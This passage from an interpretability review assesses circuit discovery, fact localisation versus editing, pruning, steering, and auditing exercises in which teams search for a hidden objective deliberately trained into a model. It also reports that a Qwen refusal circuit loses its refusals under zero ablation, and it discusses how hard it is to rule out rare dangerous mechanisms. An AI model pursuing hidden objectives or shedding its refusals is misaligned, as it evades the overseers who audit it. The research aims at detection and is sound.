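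All the figures are for IOI. Patching each connection exactly gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2, but on the known circuit it tended to rank false connections above true ones. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this method because it is slow. They also point out that removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Because there is only one known circuit, the AUROC column is weak evidence about which method is best in general.

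EAP-IG did best overall on the ordinary models, and *Circuit Condensation* (2026) still describes it as the usual leader on this benchmark. Plain EAP did well on GPT-2, which supports the view that its poor results on InterpBench came from how those models were trained.

The other half of the benchmark evaluates methods for finding a variable. For example, a researcher might hypothesize that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. If the researcher copies the carry from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

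DAS did best overall, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than individual neurons. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, DAS reached 88 per cent accuracy in the best layer of Google's Gemma-2 and 84 per cent in Meta's Llama-3.1. For the carry in addition, it reached only 37 and 66 per cent. We don't know how these models add, so we can't tell whether DAS missed the carry or the models use some other method. The high scores are ambiguous too, because a private test set doesn't protect against dormant pathways.

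### Locating a fact and editing it

Knowing where a model stores a fact might help researchers change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used causal tracing, a form of denoising. In their example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with probability 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations of a few neighbouring MLP layers at one token and measures how much of the probability returns.

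"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, then edited them with ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Earlier work had recommended editing layer 6, based on tracing results averaged across facts. If tracing shows where to edit, edits at layer 6 should work best for the facts that tracing locates there.

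The tracing results did little to predict the success of an edit. The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

This result may partly reflect how little variation tracing had left to explain, since ROME's average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The strongest positive relationship came from fine-tuning the model to give the right answer despite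 the noise, which is the task most like tracing.

These results are further evidence that a successful edit reveals little about where a model stores a fact. If we treat the average scores as rough success rates, an edit succeeds 99 per cent of the time at the recommended layer and at least 96 per cent of the time at most others. The likelihood ratio is at most about 1.03, so a successful edit would raise confidence that the layer stores the fact from 20 per cent to at most about 20.5 per cent. It would be more informative to edit several other layers as well and check whether edits work better at the proposed layer.

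The results don't refute causal tracing as a way to find where a model carries information. Hase and colleagues think tracing and editing answer different questions, because an edit at one layer can override information that the model adds at others. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Tracing had also drawn attention to the subject's last token, where ROME does work better on average than at other tokens. The experiments covered only short factual prompts and two models, so localisation may still help with other kinds of editing.

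### Circuit-guided changes and matched baselines

A circuit-guided change can work for reasons that have little to do with the circuit. To check for this, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on yes-or-no questions. In one version they updated only the 30 per cent of components that a circuit method ranked highest, in another a random 30 per cent, and in the third all the components.

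Training all the parameters damaged the model's general ability to predict text. Training only the circuit did little damage, but training a random selection of parameters did equally little, so the benefit came from training fewer parameters. Across 16 comparisons, circuit selection changed accuracy on the trained task by an average of −0.001 relative to random selection.

Pruning gave a different result. Seth and colleagues removed the 30 per cent of the model's attention heads and MLP blocks that each method ranked lowest. The best circuit method preserved 99 per cent of the original accuracy, compared with 52 per cent for random removal, so a circuit can help identify which components to keep. An ordinary method based on the training loss did slightly better, at 103 per cent.

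The model pruned using EAP-IG kept only 57 per cent of its original accuracy, even though the EAP-IG circuit scored well for faithfulness. Across ten methods, circuits with higher patching scores tended to produce worse pruned models, with a correlation of −0.78. But the model pruned using EAP-IG answered only about 43 per cent of questions correctly, which is worse than guessing. The same is true of five of the nine pruned models for which the paper lists scores, so the ranking among them doesn't mean much. The experiment also used one model, one task and one random seed, and Seth and colleagues report that the sign of the correlation changes between tasks. The results show that faithfulness is an unreliable guide to pruning, but they don't show that faithful circuits are generally worse for it.

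The evidence on steering is mixed as well. *CircuitSteer* (2026) steers a model through a small set of connected features from a sparse autoencoder. When the researchers replaced the learned features with random ones, they found no usable setting on either of two tasks in Llama. Adding ordinary steering vectors at the same layers also didn't help and severely damaged the text. These controls are good evidence that the choice of features mattered. However, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* that steering through interpretable features often made text less coherent and did worse than prompting the model. Anyone who only wants to change the output therefore has reason to compare steering with prompting.

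The place where researchers can best read information may be a poor place to intervene. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) reports that probes could detect errors about equally well across layers 16 to 22 of a Qwen model, but steering corrected a net 13 decisions at layer 16 and 46 at layer 20. The paper also compares two interventions on another model. Their net gains were similar, at 40 and 39 decisions, but one moved seven more decisions to a new wrong action than the other.

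### Predicting failures and finding hidden objectives

An explanation can also be useful if it tells someone which inputs will make a model fail. Wang and colleagues used one to predict that an extra mention of Mary would confuse GPT-2, and Gao and colleagues used one to predict failures on very long lists. Neither team tested whether people without the explanation would have found similar failures. A researcher could test this by giving two groups the same model and the same amount of time, but showing only one group the explanation. If both groups find about the same number of failures, the explanation may still be true, but it hasn't helped with this task. The same design works for adversarial inputs, which people construct to make a model fail.

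Auditing exercises can combine this kind of test with a known answer. One team trains a model to pursue a hidden objective, and other teams try to find it. Auditors don't need a complete circuit, because a single suspicious feature may suggest a question to ask the model or a set of training documents to search, and ordinary behavioural tests can then confirm the objective. A partial explanation can therefore be useful even if it is wrong about most of the mechanism.

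A success is evidence for the value of interpretability only if teams without it do worse. Suppose teams with interpretability tools find the objective in 8 of 10 models. If teams with only prompts and training data find it in 7, the tools have added little. If those teams find it in only 2, the tools are probably responsible for the difference, provided that the teams had similar skill and time. A deliberately trained objective may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident, so the success rate may be lower on ordinary models.

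*Circuit Condensation* cites evidence that further training can make an earlier localisation out of date, even when the circuit keeps the same function. An explanation that helped someone audit one version of a model therefore needs checking again on the next version.

### How complete an explanation needs to be

The uses described so far need different amounts of the mechanism.

| Use | What the explanation has to cover | What can stay unexplained |
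|---|---|---|
| Steering | One part that can change the output | The rest of the mechanism, if the side effects are acceptable |
| Predicting a failure | The step that goes wrong | Anything that doesn't affect that step |
| Removing an ability | Every pathway that can produce it | Pathways that can't produce it |
| Ruling out a dangerous mechanism | Everything that could cause the behaviour on any relevant input | Only parts that can't contribute |

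Mueller and colleagues make a similar distinction by scoring circuits in two ways. One score measures how well a method finds components that improve performance, which may be enough for someone who wants to encourage a behaviour. The other, which is needed to describe the full algorithm, measures how closely the circuit matches the whole model, including components that lower performance, such as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit.

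The difference matters for safety behaviour too. Seth and colleagues looked for a circuit that makes a Qwen model refuse harmful requests. When they kept the circuit and patched everything else with activations from harmless requests, 85 per cent of the difference between harmful and harmless requests remained. But when they replaced everything else with zeros, the model leaned further towards compliance on harmful requests than it normally does on harmless ones. Someone who made a smaller model by keeping only this circuit could therefore lose the refusals, even though the circuit contained 256 of the original 364 components. This doesn't prove that the circuit is wrong, because the zeros may have been misleading.

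A claim that a model has no dangerous mechanism is the hardest to support, because such a mechanism could be in the unexplained part. A high average score provides little evidence against a mechanism that is rarely active. If the mechanism responds to one prompt in a million and the explanation fails completely on those prompts, the average score falls by only 0.0001 percentage points. An explanation that accounts for 99.9 per cent of behaviour could therefore easily miss it.

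How much a failed search should lower confidence that a mechanism exists depends on the chance that the search would have found it if it existed. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a mechanism, and her search finds nothing. The table assumes that the search never reports a mechanism that isn't there.

| Chance of finding the mechanism if it exists | Remaining chance that it exists |
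|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

She can estimate the first column by planting mechanisms in copies of the model and counting how many her search finds. But the estimate depends heavily on what she plants, as it did for Liu and Chen's clamping test. If she plants only mechanisms that are easy to find, the risk could still be close to the original 10 per cent after a search of the model itself finds nothing.
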